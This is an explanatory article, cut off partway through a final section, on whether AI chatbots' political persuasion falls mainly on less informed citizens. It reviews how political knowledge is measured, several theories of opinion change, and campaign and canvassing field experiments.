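# Whether AI Political Influence Is Concentrated Among Low-Information Citizens

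## What it would mean for AI influence to be concentrated

AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. About half of American adults reported using such tools in a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In experiments, talking with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side can shift a person's political attitudes, so researchers, journalists and regulators face the question of whose attitudes shift.

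A common view is that chatbots mostly sway people who know little about politics. *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, a Scientific American article about two sets of experiments from 2025, reports that "people who were less informed about politics overall were the most persuadable", but it gives no figure for the difference.

That sentence is about what happens once researchers have arranged a conversation. Readers could easily also take it to mean that less informed people have more political conversations with chatbots, that their votes are the ones an AI campaign would change, or that they account for most of whatever effect AI has on an election. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, expect that the people who raise politics with a chatbot are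 mostly the politically engaged, whose attitudes tend to be hard to change. They base this on older research and did not measure it, but if they are right, the people whose views would shift furthest seldom discuss politics with a chatbot.

### Political knowledge and the quiz

The standard definition of political knowledge is the stock of political facts that a person keeps in long-term memory. It comes from a 1996 book by the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, and *The Question(s) of Political Knowledge* (Barabas, Jerit and colleagues, 2014) adopts it. Researchers usually measure political knowledge with a short quiz, and many use the five questions that *Measuring Political Knowledge* (Delli Carpini and Keeter, 1993) recommended for American surveys.

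To find good questions, the two researchers asked 111 political scientists what citizens ought to know, then asked 610 American adults 42 factual questions by telephone in 1989. They looked for questions that separated people with high total scores from people with low ones. They chose the final five, which are shortened here, through a similar analysis of national election surveys from 1990 and 1991.

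| Question | Correct answers, 1990–91 |
|---|---|
| What office does the vice president (given by name) hold? | 84% |
| Who decides whether a law is constitutional? | 68% |
| Which party is more conservative? | 57% |
| Which party has the most members in the House of Representatives? | 55% |
| What majority does Congress need to override a presidential veto? | 37% |

The easiest question identifies people with almost no contact with politics, and the veto question distinguishes among people who know more about politics. Interviewers introduce the quiz by saying that many people don't know the answers, which discourages guessing.

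Five questions can substitute for a much longer test because people who know one area of national politics tend to know the others. In the 1989 survey, the correlations between five areas of knowledge, including institutions, parties and public figures, ran from .52 to .94 (0 means the scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly). A short quiz also gives some indication of how people talk about politics. Delli Carpini and Keeter invited 21 respondents from a local survey to two-hour group discussions and counted the facts each used. A four-question quiz predicted that count better than education, income, media use or interest in politics did.

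Researchers who classify citizens as low-information have to choose what counts as a low score for political knowledge. *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics*, a review of the American evidence, describes the average citizen as "poorly informed but not uninformed". A cutoff at the middle of the scale therefore puts many fairly ordinary voters in the low group, while a cutoff at the bottom tenth includes only people who can barely name an officeholder. As a result, two studies of "the less informed" can cover quite different people.

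A low score also doesn't show a lack of intelligence. Delli Carpini and Keeter treat knowledge as a resource that people build up over time, and think people of modest cognitive ability can acquire the facts that citizenship calls for. Scores also depend on which questions are asked. Women score lower than men on most standard quizzes, but Barabas and colleagues describe earlier studies in which the gap closed or reversed on questions about female politicians or policies of particular concern to women. *The Fact of Experience (2017)* goes further, arguing that people at all levels of engagement interpret political information through their own experience, which a count of facts misses. That is a fair objection to using the quiz to measure civic competence, but it has less force here because the claim about chatbots is about people who know few facts.

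### Interest, education and other substitutes

Many studies use a substitute for a knowledge quiz, commonly political interest, which is how much attention people say they pay to politics. Interest is correlated with knowledge, but a person can follow politics closely and get the facts wrong, or remember a good deal from school and never look at the news.

Education is another proxy for political knowledge. Delli Carpini and Keeter's 1996 book called it the strongest single predictor of that knowledge, but it doesn't measure the knowledge directly. Schools mainly teach how government works, and when Barabas and colleagues analysed more than 300 knowledge questions, the link between education and correct answers varied considerably with the type of question.

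They sort questions by whether the fact is old or recent and whether it concerns government in general or a particular policy. The second distinction matters a good deal for chatbot research because a persuasive conversation usually deals with one policy. They quote the political scientist Martin Gilens, who observed that many people with full marks on general knowledge lack policy facts that would change their judgment. Delli Carpini and Keeter also warned that general scores may be a poor measure of what people know about narrow subjects such as tax codes. Someone who answers all five questions correctly may know nothing about universal basic income, and could be as open as anyone else to new arguments about it.

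Some studies measure knowledge by asking people to rate their own. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had Americans rate their knowledge of economic topics from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("a great deal"). Everyone in the main sample held at least one view that academic economists mostly reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. People who are confident but mistaken can rate themselves highly, so the scale partly measures confidence. A result for self-rated knowledge of one topic cannot confirm or refute a claim about people who score low on a general quiz.

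### Beliefs, attitudes and votes

"Sway", like "informed", can mean several things. A chatbot may change a person's factual beliefs, their opinion of a policy or candidate, or their behavior, including how they vote.

Druckman (2021), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, sets out a common model of how beliefs and attitudes connect. An attitude is a weighted sum of evaluations:

Attitude = Σ vᵢ × wᵢ

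Here vᵢ is how good or bad the person thinks the thing is in some respect, wᵢ is how much that respect counts for them, and the weights add up to 1. Druckman's example is a housing development that a person thinks will help the economy and harm the environment. Suppose the economic evaluation is +2 with a weight of 0.6, and the environmental one is −3 with a weight of 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The attitude is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. If a chatbot persuades this person that the environmental harm is smaller, say −1, the attitude rises to +0.8. For a neighbour who gives the environment a weight of only 0.05, the same change of belief raises the attitude by 0.1.

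A large change in factual belief may barely change an attitude. Christian Hoffmann, a researcher in political communication at Leipzig, says in heise's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* that people are quite willing to adjust their knowledge of a controversial topic, but not necessarily their attitude. In the same article, Felix Simon of Oxford adds that a change in preference doesn't necessarily change a vote. A voter whose rating of a candidate falls from 90 to 80 will probably still choose that candidate.

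Studies of AI and politics use all three kinds of outcome. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured knowledge and found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used search engines. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured agreement with statements about economics. Velez and colleagues measured support for a universal basic income and also recoded one survey answer as a hypothetical ballot, which is closer to a vote but still a survey answer. If less informed people learn more from a chatbot, that may only be because they had more to learn, and they won't necessarily vote differently.

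### The four factors behind a vote shift

For elections, the quantity of interest is how much each group adds to a change in the result. It is the product of four factors:

**Contribution to the vote shift = share of the population × turnout × exposure × susceptibility**

*Share of the population* is the fraction of eligible voters in the group, which depends on where the researcher draws the line for low knowledge. *Turnout* is the fraction of the group that votes. *Exposure* is the fraction that receives political content from an AI system. *Susceptibility* is the net change in vote choice, among those who receive the content, toward the side it argues for. Multiplying these four terms for each group and adding the results gives the total shift as a fraction of all eligible voters. Dividing that by overall turnout gives the shift as a fraction of votes cast.

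AI influence is concentrated among low-information citizens in the full sense if their share of this total is clearly larger than their share of the population. A high value on one factor is not enough. If a conversation moves them twice as far as it moves other people, but they are half as likely to have one, the two differences cancel. Any shortfall in turnout then pushes their contribution below their population share. Such a shortfall is plausible because Delli Carpini and Keeter found a correlation of .43 between scores on their five questions and political participation.

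Research on vaccine misinformation has a real case of this kind, though it concerns messages rather than groups of voters. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes work by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who tested 130 headlines in experiments and combined the results with Facebook's viewing figures. Content that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced intentions to get vaccinated the most per view. But it received only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views, and the researchers estimated that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content reduced those intentions 46 times as much overall.

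The idea of separating exposure from effect is an old one in persuasion research. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, compare studies by their persuasion rate, the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

The y terms are the shares of the treatment and control groups that adopt the behaviour, the e terms are the shares that receive the message, and y₀ is the share that would have adopted it without any message. In their example, letters raise turnout by only one percentage point, but if just 10% of the treatment group received a letter and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

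Susceptibility here is the persuasion rate multiplied by the share of people left to persuade. Two groups with the same persuasion rate can therefore differ in susceptibility if more people in one already agreed with the message. A researcher who finds that less informed people moved further should check how many people in each group agreed beforehand.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies the same separation to chatbots and argues that most earlier research measured only the effect after exposure. According to AIhub, Rand, a senior author of the experiments that Scientific American covered, also points out that chatbots can persuade people only if people engage with them. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the participants whose chatbot had instructions to argue about universal basic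 income never encountered the subject in eight weeks.

The formula counts people who change their vote, but not people whom a chatbot leads to vote or stay home. It measures net movement, so the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides may largely cancel out. Its susceptibility figure should describe the group members who both vote and have political conversations with AI. Experiments usually pay people to have these conversations, including people who would never have started one, so the average response in an experiment may be higher or lower than the response among those members.

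### How experiments measure susceptibility

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher recruits 400 people who oppose a new tram line. They take a knowledge quiz and rate their support for the tram from 0 to 100. The researcher splits them by quiz score into a low group and a high group of 200 each. Within each group, a coin toss decides whether a chatbot argues for the tram or chats about gardening with each person. Everyone then rates the tram again.

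| Group | Average before | After the tram chat | After the gardening chat | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low knowledge | 30 | 44 | 36 | 8 |
| High knowledge | 30 | 38 | 31 | 7 |

The coin toss is random assignment, which makes the people in the two chats alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Apart from chance, any later difference between them therefore comes from the chat. That difference, 7.5 points for the whole sample, is the treatment effect. The gardening chat is a placebo, which takes the same time but contains no argument about trams. Chen and colleagues used a video on an unrelated subject as their placebo. In their first experiment, people who talked with a chatbot about college tuition for undocumented immigrants ended up 0.363 points more favourable, on a five-point scale, than people who watched the video.

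The figures 8 and 7 are subgroup effects. Political knowledge moderates the effect of AI to the extent that they differ, here by one point.

After the tram chat, ratings rose by 14 points in the low group and 8 in the high group. But low-knowledge people also rose by 6 points after talking about gardening, so the tram chat probably didn't cause all of their 14-point rise. Comparing only the ratings before and after the tram chat would therefore make less informed people seem almost twice as persuadable. Anyone who picks a very low number partly by chance will tend to pick a higher one next time, and people with loosely held opinions do this more. Delli Carpini and Keeter's data suggest that this is a real problem, because people with lower quiz scores gave less stable answers from 1990 to 1991 on ideology, defence spending and race, although not on party loyalty.

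The problem arises whenever a chatbot argues against each person's starting position, as many do in these studies. For a similar reason, Orchinik and Rand caution in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) that the overall changes in their data "are not clean causal estimates of persuasion". They did randomise a warning about AI persuasion, so the comparison between people with and without the warning is sound. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that agreement with a misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Everyone in that comparison held the misconception beforehand and everyone had the conversation, so some of the fall may have happened anyway.

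It also matters which treatment effect the moderator is supposed to change. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that self-rated knowledge altered their results, but the treatment they randomised was a message saying that ChatGPT was biased. Their test therefore shows whether knowledge changes the response to that message, not whether it changes the response to the chatbot.

Researchers need to measure a moderator before the treatment. If people took the quiz after the tram chat, some would have learned facts from the chatbot and moved into the high-knowledge group, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. Even when the quiz comes first, political knowledge isn't randomly assigned. Better-informed people also differ in age, schooling and strength of opinion, any of which could explain a gap between the subgroup effects. That may not matter to a campaign choosing whom to contact,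 since it only needs to know whose views change. But anyone who hopes to protect voters by teaching them more about politics needs to know whether the knowledge itself causes the gap.

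## What theories of opinion change predict

In *Information Flow and the Stability of Partisan Attitudes* (1962), the political scientist Philip Converse discussed the finding that people who often switched sides from one election to the next knew less about politics than people who didn't. This seemed paradoxical because most people assumed that voters change their political views because information and arguments reach them.

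Researchers have since developed several theories of how knowledge affects persuasion. Three suggest, for different reasons, that less informed people will usually change their opinions more when a researcher arranges a conversation. A fourth suggests that everyone's opinions will change by about the same amount.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Converse's explanation was that a message has to reach a person, and the person then has to fail to resist it. Knowledge makes the first more likely and the second less likely. John Zaller's *Bringing Converse Back In* (1990) describes the result: moderately sophisticated voters are sometimes the easiest to persuade in a campaign, because they pay enough attention to hear its messages but lack the sophistication to resist them. The social psychologist William McGuire proposed a similar model in the late 1960s, and Zaller built on both in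 a 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, gives the book's central equation:

Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception)

The last term is the probability that a person accepts a message they have received, meaning one they have both encountered and understood. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, explains that people resist arguments that conflict with their values or party loyalties only if they know enough to see the conflict. A conservative who has never heard that a carbon levy is mainly a left-wing proposal has little reason to resist arguments for it.

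The numbers in the following example are illustrative, although Enns reports that Zaller also used 0.1 and 0.9 for reception among the least and most aware people.

| | Low knowledge | Middle | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the message | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Accepts it after receiving it | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Changes view in a campaign | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Changes view if everyone receives it | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

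In the campaign, the middle-information group is most likely to change its view, because the low-information group rarely hears the message and the high-information group rarely accepts it. When researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, however, almost everyone receives the message. If reception is 1 for every group, the likelihood of changing one's view falls steadily as information rises. The low-information group is then 12 times as likely to change its view as the high-information group, compared with 1.3 times in the campaign, even though no group has become more or less willing to accept the argument.

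People paid to talk with a chatbot are certain to encounter its message, but they may not understand it. If only 40% of the low group follow the argument, their figure drops to 0.24, and the middle group is again the easiest to persuade. A chatbot that explains itself clearly therefore brings the result closer to the steady decline.

The pattern also depends on the topic. According to Wikisum's *Zaller*, student notes on the 1992 book, the least aware are most open to influence when messages are very intense, as in a presidential election, while the most aware are most open when they have little partisan reason to resist, as early in a primary campaign. If every group in the example accepted the message at the same rate of 0.6, the campaign would change the views of 6%, 30% and 54% of them, from least to most aware, and a paid conversation would move them all equally. On this account, a chatbot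 experiment should find that persuasion differs greatly between less and more knowledgeable people on familiar party disputes, but only slightly on topics where the parties have no clear positions.

Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested Zaller's theory on the 1988 Canadian election, which centered on a free trade agreement with the United States. They used interviews with 3,609 voters conducted over the 47 days of the campaign. Reception rose with awareness, as the theory predicts. Among the most aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who knew this, awareness didn't strengthen the link between their loyalties and their opinion of the agreement. For those inclined against the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell over the campaign by 0.66 at the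 lowest level of awareness and by 0.55 at the highest.

These voters were moving towards their own side, so the figures are weak evidence about resistance to the other side's arguments. Still, the difference is far smaller than the theory predicts. The researchers concede that a defender of Zaller could dispute how intense or familiar the free trade debate was. They consider this room for dispute a weakness of the theory, because it makes almost any result easy to explain afterwards.

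Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, argues that the core model still works when researchers apply it properly. But he also accepts the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions on issues, then give those positions little weight when they choose a candidate. This finding limits what the model can explain about elections.

Another objection, from Enns, is that news usually contains messages from both sides. Suppose it contains 20 liberal messages and 10 conservative ones. An unaware person who receives a tenth of them gets 2 liberal and 1 conservative, while an aware person who receives nine tenths gets 18 and 9. For both people, two-thirds of the messages are liberal. If opinion follows the proportion of messages, their opinions should move together whenever the news changes. Enns found that the opinions of more and less informed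 Americans did move together on the Vietnam War and defence spending.

A chatbot conversation adds arguments from a single source, unlike a change in the news, which reaches everyone in proportion. In Zaller's model, the chance that someone gives a conservative answer in a survey is the conservative share of the considerations in their mind. Suppose a politically unaware person holds 2 liberal considerations and 1 conservative one, while an aware person holds 18 and 9. If a chatbot gives each of them five new conservative arguments and both accept all five, the conservative share rises from 33% to 75% for the unaware person and from 33% to 44% for the aware person. The unaware person moves about four times as far, despite being no more gullible, because they held fewer considerations to begin with.

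### Updating an uncertain belief

In Bayesian models, a person's certainty plays much the same role as that stock of old arguments. These models treat a belief as an estimate with some uncertainty and use the rules of probability to combine it with new evidence. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, describes the version that political scientists have argued over most, in which the belief and the evidence are each represented by a bell curve centered on a best guess. The updated belief is an average of the two best guesses, weighted toward the more precise one.

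Let m be the person's starting view and P its variance, which is large when the person is unsure. Let x be the view that the message supports and M its variance, which is large when the person finds the message unreliable. Precision is 1 divided by variance, so the weighted average is:

New view = (m/P + x/M) / (1/P + 1/M)

Multiplying the top and bottom by P × M gives (M × m + P × x) / (P + M). Subtracting the starting view m leaves the amount of movement:

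**Shift = P / (P + M) × (x − m)**

Suppose a resident rates a proposed tram line at 30 out of 100, and a chatbot argues for a rating of 50, a gap of 20 points. Let the message have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20, so that M is 400. If the resident's own view also has a standard deviation of 20, the rating rises by 400/800 of the gap, or 10 points. If the resident is more certain, with a standard deviation of 5, it rises by 25/425 of the gap, or about 1.2 points.

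Political knowledge doesn't appear in this formula. It can make a difference only through the three things that do:

- **Certainty.** People who know more about a topic may be surer of their view, which makes P smaller.
- **The gap.** They may have heard the argument before and already taken it into account, so that little distance remains between their view and the one it supports.
- **The reliability of the message.** They may be better at spotting a weak argument, which makes M larger, or at recognising a sound one, which makes it smaller and lets them move further.

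People can easily be more or less certain of their opinions than their knowledge would suggest. Someone who can't say which party controls Congress may be certain that immigration should fall, because certainty can come from values, personal experience or loyalty to a group. An economist may know a lot about universal basic income and still be unsure whether to support it, having read good studies on both sides. Certainty also varies by topic, whereas a quiz on general political knowledge gives each person a single score.

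As a result, comparing people by quiz score can hide most of the differences in how far they move. Suppose 60% of low scorers and 40% of high scorers are unsure about the tram (a standard deviation of 20), and everyone else is sure (a standard deviation of 5). Low scorers will move by 6.5 points on average and high scorers by 4.7. Unsure people move more than eight times as far as sure people, but low scorers move only 1.4 times as far as high scorers.

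Druckman likewise treats political sophistication as a cause that usually works through more direct ones, including how firmly people hold their attitudes. The evidence on firmness is mixed. In one experiment in Druckman's review, people with stronger views on campaign finance reform changed their opinions significantly less. In another set of experiments, messages about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty persuaded people regardless of how extreme their views were or how important those views were to them.

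A more general problem is that Bayesian theory can fit almost any result, because it doesn't restrict how people judge the evidence. Coppock gives the example of climate sceptics who think there is a 1% chance that climate change is real. They read a report that the earth is warming, which they believe scientists would publish with probability 0.99 if climate change were real and 0.98 if it were not. By Bayes' rule, their belief rises only from 1% to 1.01%, so they hardly change their minds even though they follow the rule perfectly. An experiment can therefore test the theory only if researchers measure people's certainty and their opinion of the evidence, or make firm assumptions about both.

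### Defending a view already held

Theories of motivated reasoning hold that people sometimes want an accurate answer and sometimes want to keep the answer they have. Taber and Lodge (2006) argue in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* that knowledge helps people keep the answer they have because it gives them "ammunition" against unwelcome arguments.

Two experiments on gun control and affirmative action involved 126 and 136 students in introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University. The analysis compared students who scored in the top and bottom thirds on a 17-question knowledge quiz. In one task, students picked eight of 16 arguments to read, knowing only which organisation each came from. The most knowledgeable chose sources on their own side 70–75% of the time.

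In another task, the researchers told students to be even-handed and then had them rate four arguments from each side. Knowledgeable students spent longer on arguments they disagreed with. When students in the second experiment wrote down their thoughts, almost all their comments on opposing arguments were hostile, and the knowledgeable students showed this bias more strongly.

Taber and Lodge then checked whether attitudes became more extreme. The top third polarised on both topics in both tasks, although two of these four results passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. The bottom third polarised in one of the four cases.

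The experiments also give some evidence that knowledge and certainty are separate traits. Taber and Lodge measured students' knowledge and how strongly they felt about each topic. Students with more knowledge tended to prefer sources that shared their views in both experiments and on both topics, but the link between strength of feeling and this preference was inconsistent.

These results fit the idea that informed people are harder to persuade, but they don't measure persuasion by a one-sided message. Every student could see arguments from both sides, and there was no control group that saw none. The bottom third of a university politics class also probably knows more about politics than many voters. And the students read fixed texts, whereas a chatbot can respond to each objection, which may reduce the advantage of having many.

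It is also unclear how strongly motivated reasoning should work against a message. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a panel discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Andrew Little said that models of motivated reasoning often predict that people will respond less to information, but seldom that they will move in the opposite direction. This suggests that when a chatbot argues against people's views, the best informed will move less than others but still move towards its position.

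Knowledge and careful thought can also make people easier to persuade. Druckman describes an experiment on environmental policy in which people who thought harder responded to the arguments, while those who made less effort followed their party. Some chatbot studies measure a related trait, need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. If chatbots persuade mainly by giving reasons, the people most able to assess them could respond more, at least when the reasons are good.

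### Moving in parallel

Coppock claims that people respond to persuasive information "in the same direction and by about the same amount", however far apart their initial views are. The change is usually small, around five percentage points for something like an opinion article or a video advertisement, and about a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

In one of Coppock's examples, he and two colleagues randomly assigned people to read or not read an article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. They ran the experiment first with about 1,000 Americans from an online labour market and then with policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. In both samples, reading the article made Democrats and Republicans more favourable to a flat tax by between half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale. The policy professionals almost certainly knew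 more about politics than the online workers did, so the similar results count somewhat against the idea that knowledge protects people from persuasion. But the two samples differed in many other ways, and the experiment was designed to compare Democrats with Republicans.

Coppock separates a strong and a weak form of the claim. The strong form is that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone. A large enough experiment can easily refute this, and he doesn't defend it. The weak form is that messages don't push some people in the opposite direction. The claim that groups respond in broadly similar ways falls between the two, and it allows differences that matter here. Coppock gives effects of three and five points as an example of responses that differ but are similar in practice. If two groups of equal size moved by those amounts, the group that moved five points would account for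 62.5% of the total movement. Critics on the 2023 panel raised the same difficulty about parties. John Sides asked whether it would still be persuasion in parallel if Democrats moved two or three times as far as Republicans.

Coppock's list of groups that change their opinions alike includes people with more and less education, but it doesn't divide people by political knowledge. On the panel, Druckman noted that the book doesn't explore differences in people's ability and motivation to process a message. The book also leaves out what Coppock calls group cues, which are signals about which party or kind of person supports a policy. Eunji Kim, another panellist, argued that most political messages today contain them. A chatbot's messages are similar to those Coppock studied if it only gives reasons, and less similar if it mentions what each party thinks.

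Several mental processes could produce parallel movement. Coppock (2016), a dissertation with 20 survey experiments, explained it with a Bayesian model. The later book draft says only that if people are Bayesians, they must judge evidence in similar ways. If the model represents beliefs as bell curves, parallel movement would also require people to be similarly certain and similarly far from the message's position. In that version, someone 40 points away from the chatbot's position should move twice as far as an equally certain person 20 points away, which would bring their views closer together. Under parallel persuasion, both move by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same.

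### Observations that would separate the accounts

If less informed people move further in a chatbot experiment, that result alone can't show why, because it fits three of the accounts.

| Account | Who moves most in an ordinary campaign | Who moves most in a one-sided conversation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception and acceptance | Often the moderately informed | The least informed, if they follow the argument | The peak shifts towards the least informed as exposure rises |
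| Bayesian updating | People who are unsure and meet new evidence | People who are unsure or far from the message | The knowledge gap disappears among people who are equally sure, equally far away and equally trusting |
| Motivated reasoning | People with few counterarguments | People with few counterarguments, when they disagree with the message | The gap appears mainly for unwelcome messages and grows with the number of counterarguments |
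| Persuasion in parallel | No group by much, if all receive the same message | No group by much | Gaps stay small across many topics |

Researchers could test the role of reception by assigning some people to a political conversation and leaving others free to start one. If the moderately informed changed their views most in the free group and the least informed did so in the assigned group, reception would explain the difference more simply than the other accounts.

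To test the Bayesian account, researchers would need to ask people before the conversation how sure they are about the topic, where they stand on it and how much they trust the source. If well-informed people still moved less than uninformed people who gave the same answers, something other than certainty, starting position and trust would have to explain the difference.

Reception and motivated reasoning are harder to tell apart because both suggest that informed people resist arguments against their own side. They differ on why less informed people resist less. In Zaller's theory of reception, the main reason is that they don't know an argument conflicts with their loyalties. In Taber and Lodge's theory of motivated reasoning, they lack the facts and arguments to rebut it. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of the participants which party supports the proposal being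 argued for. If Zaller is right, less informed people who learn this should begin to resist, and the gap in resistance between them and informed people should narrow. If Taber and Lodge are right, most of the gap should remain, because a party label doesn't supply counterarguments.

A study supports persuasion in parallel only if its estimates are precise enough to rule out a meaningful gap between groups, such as one group changing its views twice as much as another. Failing to detect a difference is not enough, because small experiments often miss differences that exist.

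## Evidence from campaigns and information studies without AI

Political scientists have tested how advertisements, letters and doorstep conversations affect voters. Few of these experiments compare people with high and low scores on a knowledge quiz. But they cover contests ranging from a presidential election between two famous candidates to a judicial race without party labels, so they give some idea of whether people are persuaded because they know little about politics in general or about the particular choice they face.

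### Advertisements in a presidential campaign

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran the same experiment in 29 weeks of the 2016 American presidential campaign, between the March primaries and election day. In a typical week, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,000 people, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to watch one of two current campaign advertisements, both of them, or a car insurance advertisement instead. In total, they tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 separate comparisons.

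The average advertisement moved ratings of its target candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects varied little between advertisements, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.07 points for ratings and two percentage points for votes.

Coppock and colleagues compared viewers by only one personal trait, party loyalty. Democrats responded 0.035 points more than Republicans, and independents 0.023 points more, but neither difference was statistically significant. They conclude that the effectiveness of advertisements doesn't vary greatly from person to person.

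The experiments constrain the absolute difference in effects between groups much more tightly than the ratio. The gap between independents and Republicans has a standard error of 0.051, so it could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.12 points, when the average effect was only about 0.05. An advertisement is therefore unlikely to move independents half a point further than Republicans, but the experiments can't rule out that it moves them two or three times as far.

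The researchers also didn't examine political knowledge, interest in politics or need for cognition, because they spent their budget on many short surveys instead of a few long ones.

However, the weekly results show how a single study can mislead. One estimate in early May was nearly −0.5 points and one in October was above +0.5, but the estimates varied no more across all the weeks than chance would produce. A researcher who had run only one of those two experiments might have based a theory of persuadable voters on that one estimate.

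Some campaigns deliberately target less informed people. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an $8.9 million programme of social media advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in 2020. The programme ran for eight months in five battleground states, and everyone in the experiment was a "persuadable" voter with moderate or low political information. The experiment found no evidence that the advertising raised or lowered turnout on average, so a large budget and a less informed audience don't guarantee a large effect. But turnout is a different outcome from vote choice, and without a well-informed group, the experiment can't show whether these voters respond more than others.

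### Letters, calls and doorstep conversations

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine studies of their own. In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts randomly selected voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it didn't contact. The table shows the average effects in the earlier experiments.

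| Contest and timing | Effect on vote choice (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

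An effect of 0.13 points means that late contact in a general election persuades about one voter in 800. Ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a proposal, show a clear effect. The estimate for primaries is larger but much less certain, since its interval includes zero.

In Zaller's model, an effect could be small because inattentive voters never take the message in. The nine new studies largely rule out that explanation. Canvassers from Working America, a national canvassing organisation, visited voters at home in 2015 and 2016 and held either a political or a placebo conversation with each voter they reached. The voters later answered surveys that seemed unconnected with the visit. The political script began with the issue that mattered most to the voter and then described the candidates' records on it. These visits are the closest equivalent in the older research to a paid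 conversation with a chatbot.

These conversations still had almost no effect late in a general election. When Kalla and Broockman combined them with earlier studies of calls and visits, the average effect was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The same canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, so a lack of skill alone doesn't explain the small effect.

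One explanation the researchers offer is that by the end of a general election campaign, the media have already told voters most of what they care to know about the candidates. The other is that the party label on the ballot gives most voters enough reason to choose. Primaries and ballot measures usually lack both the heavy media coverage and the party label, so comparing them with general elections can't show which of the two matters.

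In August and September 2016, canvassers in Ohio argued for the Democratic candidates for president and for the Senate in the same visits. Soon afterwards, support for the Senate candidate was about six points higher than in the placebo group, while support for the presidential candidate, Hillary Clinton, was only about half a point higher. Both candidates had the same party label, but Clinton was presumably far better known, which would explain the difference well.

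The evidence is not conclusive, because chance could still account for a gap of that size, and an earlier canvass in Ohio had no measurable effect on the Senate race. The six points had also disappeared by election day, and canvassing for the same candidate in the final weeks had no effect. Voters may by then have learned from the news what the canvassers had told them in August, or they may have forgotten the conversation. Forgetting is the likelier explanation for why a television campaign by Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, lost its effect of about five points within a week, well before most voters could have learned much more about him.

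In North Carolina, canvassers left leaflets about two further contests. Support for the endorsed candidate rose by roughly nine points in a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court and by three or four points in the race for governor. Only the Supreme Court result was statistically significant. The effect was again larger in the less prominent contest, although the lack of party labels in the court race may explain the difference.

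Advertising data from 2016 give mixed evidence on whether voters are harder to persuade when they know more about the candidates. Coppock and colleagues estimated that advertisements moved ratings 0.123 points more in the general election than in the primaries, when voters knew less about the candidates. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the mix of candidates and advertisements also changed between the two periods. They also estimated that the effect on votes shrank by about 0.9 points a month as election day approached. The evidence that familiarity reduces persuasion therefore comes mainly from studies of campaign contact, and the advertising data do little to strengthen or weaken it.

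None of these comparisons sorts voters by quiz score. Kalla and Broockman found no consistent effect on independents, and no clear evidence that any particular group is persuadable from one campaign to the next. In North Carolina, the leaflet about the governor's race seemed to attract Black voters and repel white voters. The canvassing organisation hadn't expected this and learned it only from its own experiment.

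### Less aware voters in real campaigns

In *Educating the Least Informed*, a field experiment from the 2006 election, Arceneaux and Kolodny (2009) worked with a well-known liberal interest group to study how uninformed voters respond to a political message. The group had endorsed the Democratic candidates in two close Pennsylvania legislative races, and it canvassed both its core supporters and Republicans it believed shared its views.

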